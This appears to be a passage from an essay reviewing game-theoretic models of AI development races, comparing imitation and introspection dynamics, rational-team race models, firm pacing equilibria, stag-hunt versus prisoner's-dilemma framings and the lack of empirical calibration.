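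In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues measured how people revise their strategies and found that spontaneous changes were also more frequent than many models assume. The rate of these changes, which the models treat as mutation, can decide whether cooperation survives. In the public goods games of *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009), cooperation with rare mutation is possible only if players may stay out of the game. At moderate mutation rates, it can reach high levels even when everyone has to take part. Results that rely on the rare-mutation limit, including many of those on pledges and regulators, are therefore less well supported than results from the full chain.

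### A benefit that imitators cannot see

Suppose that five developers can each pay 1 into a joint safety fund, which multiplies the money by six and shares the benefit equally. Each contribution returns 1.2 to the developer that made it, so every developer does better by contributing, whatever the others do. But a developer that doesn't contribute gets the same share of the benefit and keeps its 1. Free-riders therefore earn more than contributors in any group that has both, and imitators copy the free-riders.

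In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) prove that if every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixture of the two, and experimentation favours neither strategy, then imitation can never keep average cooperation above one half. The result covers both the Fermi rule and the Moran process, for any intensity of selection and for players who contribute different amounts. The proof compares the real process with one in which all payoffs are equal. Cooperation in the equal-payoff process averages exactly one half, because swapping the names of the two strategies leaves that process unchanged. In the real process, the defectors' higher payoffs can only lower that average.

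Foster and colleagues contrast imitation with introspection, in which a player compares its payoff with what it would earn by switching strategies. They computed the long-run outcome of a public goods game for 28,000 combinations of parameters under each rule. Cooperation never exceeded one half under imitation. Under introspection, it exceeded one half in 90% of the cases where contributing raises the contributor's own payoff, and in none of the others.

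The two imitation rules also disagree with each other. The next table gives the average share of developers that contribute to the fund, with rare mutation for the first two rules and none for the third:

| How developers revise their choice | Fund multiplies money by 6 | Fund multiplies money by 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi rule, β = 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Moran process, w = 0.5 | 20% | 46% |
| Introspection, β = 1 | 55% | over 99.9% |

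The Fermi rule depends on payoff differences, so the benefit that everyone shares equally cancels out. In the Moran process, which depends on payoff ratios, a larger shared benefit makes the free-riders' payoff advantage of 1 less important.

The ceiling of one half on average cooperation under imitation doesn't apply to every model of AI safety. In a stag hunt, or in LaCroix and Mohseni's game with many small groups, cooperators out-earn defectors in some mixtures of the two. But the ceiling does apply to LaCroix and Mohseni's game if the whole industry forms one group, because a developer that ignores the norm then always earns c more than one that follows it, however large the shared loss. It also applies to a short race that all developers enter together, if only the prize counts. Safe developers then get nothing unless everyone is safe, so no safe developer ever out-earns an unsafe one.

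Imitation models are therefore least reliable for dangers that would hit everyone equally. A developer may take precautions if it considers how they would affect its own chance of survival, but it won't if it only looks at its competitors' results.

Introspection is also the more plausible rule when developers differ. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* recommends it when one player's best strategy may work badly for another, as when a start-up copies the policy of a company with a hundred times its revenue. A third possible rule is that actors judge their results against their own aspiration level. According to *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations*, such rules give the same predictions on a large class of networks, probably because they don't depend on other players' payoffs. The paper does not establish which rules people actually use.

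### Rational teams and what they know

Economists usually assume that competitors work out their best choice in advance. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race this way. Each of N teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and R, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the teams' enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When R is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

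If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/N. Lowering safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by R, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But it also adds to the danger in the 1/N of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of R/(eN), so the probability of disaster is

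1 − R/(eN),

or zero if R exceeds eN. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | R = 2, two teams | R = 2, five teams | R = 6, two teams | R = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
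| Its own capability | 19% | 44% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 8% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more danger, as in the race model of Han and colleagues, where adding competitors raises the setback risk at which imitation starts to favour safety. Agreement between such different approaches makes the conclusion more credible. An exception occurs when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

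Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. When developers imitate one another, a merger favours safety by reducing the number of teams in each race (N). But it also reduces the number of developers who can copy one another (Z), which works against safety in the table covering two to a hundred developers.

The models differ on whether more information makes development safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. If skill and enmity are both low, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. In the pledge model, by contrast, safety depends on everybody seeing a broken pledge quickly.

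### Two firms that can respond

The disagreement comes largely from timing. Armstrong and colleagues have each team choose once, so nobody can respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two profit-maximising firms change speed at any moment. (Drew Fudenberg also co-wrote several of the evolutionary results in earlier sections.)

In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability grows at that speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Once the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, δ. Each firm discounts the future at rate r.

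Suppose that the firms are level with each other and with safety research, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever a firm is ahead of it. If both race forever, profits grow at rate α − δ but may end at any moment, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r − (α − δ) + λ) times its current profit. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow more slowly and there is no risk, and the future is worth 1/(r − g(α − δ)). Pacing is worth more when

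**λ > (1 − g)(α − δ).**

Below (1 − g)(α − δ), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint isn't. Between (1 − g)(α − δ) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing forever is not, because the leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. With α = 2, δ = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research widens the range in which firms can pace themselves, and greater patience can widen it too.

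In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing but neither can achieve it alone, which makes the game a stag hunt. The outcome also depends on the starting point, because a leader already far ahead of safety research will keep racing instead of waiting for it to catch up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down when risk is high because it can foresee losing its own profits. By contrast, in the race between imitators, an unsafe industry facing an 80% setback risk would take trillions of years to reform, because a lone safe developer earns next to nothing and nobody copies it.

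Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay, when it deploys its model. The firm can then build a lead before its rival finds out that it is racing. With r = 3 and the other numbers as before, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 0.61 units of time if the hazard is 0.9, but only up to 0.09 if it is 0.6. If both firms raced, their profits would grow by 84% over the first delay and 9% over the second. With a longer delay, both firms would still earn more by pacing, but each would have reason to cheat, which turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay.

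Information about a rival's strength can be harmful when the rival cannot respond to how others use it, but it is helpful to know about a rival's conduct while others can still react. An evaluator inside a company would reveal both its strength and its conduct. The result on pacing seems the better guide to the present race, because companies adjust their plans every few months, but it covers only two equal firms, and nobody has shown how much delay five unequal firms could tolerate.

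### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The case against calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma starts from a catastrophe that would hit the winner as well as the loser. Suppose that each of two rivals either builds a superhuman AI or pauses. Whoever builds first causes a catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise it gains 1 and the other side loses 1. A catastrophe costs both sides D, and if both build, each is equally likely to be first:

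| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − p) − pD |
| **Build** | (1 − p) − pD | −pD |

Building is always better if the rival builds, but if the rival pauses, pausing is better when pD exceeds 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this threshold and a stag hunt when p is above it. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9), the threshold is a 10% risk. Above the threshold, an agreement to pause would hold without penalties, as long as each side could be sure the other would pause.

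The argument is correct as far as it goes, and it shows that a race doesn't have to be a prisoner's dilemma just because each side fears being left behind. Evolutionary theory adds that a stag hunt can still end badly. Pausing is risk-dominant only when p > 2/(2 + D), which is a stricter condition:

| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with winning (D) | Stag hunt above | Pausing is risk-dominant above |
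|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 18% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

For values between the two columns, each side would pause if it were certain that the other would, but would build if it thought the other was equally likely to pause or build. The harm from losing the race affects only the second boundary. If that harm is 3 instead of 1, the 18% in the middle row rises to 25%. Fear of losing therefore can't turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the good outcome much harder to reach.

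The outcome also depends on what each side believes about p and D. If one government thinks the risk is 15% and the other thinks it is 1%, then at D = 9 the first is in a stag hunt, while the second would build whatever the first does. An agreement without penalties then fails, even if the first government is right about the risk.

In the race model of Han and colleagues, a setback cancels only the unsafe developer's winnings, so the short race becomes a stag hunt only when the risk of a setback reaches 67%. Much of the dispute about which game describes the AI race is over whether the worst outcome is a failed company or a disaster for everyone, and how likely each is.

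### A game that may end

A stationary distribution describes a population that plays forever. If unsafe conduct can cause a catastrophe that ends the game, and the industry keeps returning to such conduct, the catastrophe is certain in the long run. The useful questions are how soon it comes and whether the industry becomes safe first.

The ten developers of the earlier stag hunt were all Unsafe 67% of the time at β = 0.1. With monthly reviews and μ = 0.001, they took 3,600 months on average to change from all Unsafe to all Safe and 1,800 to change back. If an all-Unsafe industry has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each month and an all-Safe one has none, an industry that starts all Unsafe has a 22% chance of becoming all Safe before a catastrophe. The average time to catastrophe is then 125 years, compared with 83 if the industry never reformed. If it starts all Safe, the average is 275 years.

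The long-run share is still somewhat informative, since the 125 years is 83 years divided by 67%, the share of time spent Unsafe. But the starting point now has a permanent effect, whereas a stationary distribution does not depend on it. Among industries that last a very long time under these rules, only about 38% would be Unsafe at any moment, because the unsafe ones are more likely to have ended. An observer who looked only at survivors would wrongly conclude that imitation favours safety.

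Results that compare payoffs at a given moment still hold after this change. These include the tipping points, the advantage of protecting the first developer to become safe, and the need to catch a pledge-breaker before the race is decided. Fixation probabilities also remain useful if takeovers are fast compared with the expected time to a catastrophe. Claims of the form "the industry will be safe most of the time" fail when reaching that state takes longer than the industry is likely to last.

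Rare disasters create a further problem for imitation. The race model assigns an unsafe developer its expected payoff, which includes the risk of a setback, but competitors see what it has actually earned. At a setback risk of 80%, an unsafe developer racing against a safe one has an expected payoff of 30, but until the setback happens it appears to earn 151, while two safe developers earn 51 each. Imitators who judge by visible results would copy it at any level of risk. Using expected payoffs assumes that everyone has already watched many setbacks. That may be reasonable for faulty products, but not for a catastrophe that ends the game, because no one could learn from it.

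### Numbers that nobody has measured

None of the main quantities in these models comes from data on AI companies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that few researchers have tried to quantify what proposed AI regulations would achieve, and calls for evolutionary models calibrated with experiments and field data.

The intensity of selection, β, determines how reliably developers copy more successful competitors. For races with payoffs of similar size, Han and colleagues used β = 0.1, Cimpeanu and colleagues used 1, and Fernández Domingos and Han's best fit to human players was 0.01. A developer that sees a competitor earning 10 more would copy it with a probability of 0.73, 0.99995 or 0.525, respectively. The first value allows a fair number of mistakes, the second allows almost none, and the third is close to tossing a coin.

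Data on companies could rule out some of these values, but the small number of companies limits how much researchers can learn. If the true probability of copying were 0.525, they would need about 1,500 decisions to distinguish it from a coin toss with the usual 95% confidence. Six companies that each reviewed their safety policy once a year would take about 250 years to make that many. If the probability were 0.73, about 18 decisions would be enough, and the same companies would make those in three years. So researchers could find out fairly soon whether AI companies have a strong tendency to copy their more successful competitors, if they could observe each company's precautions and agree on what counts as success.
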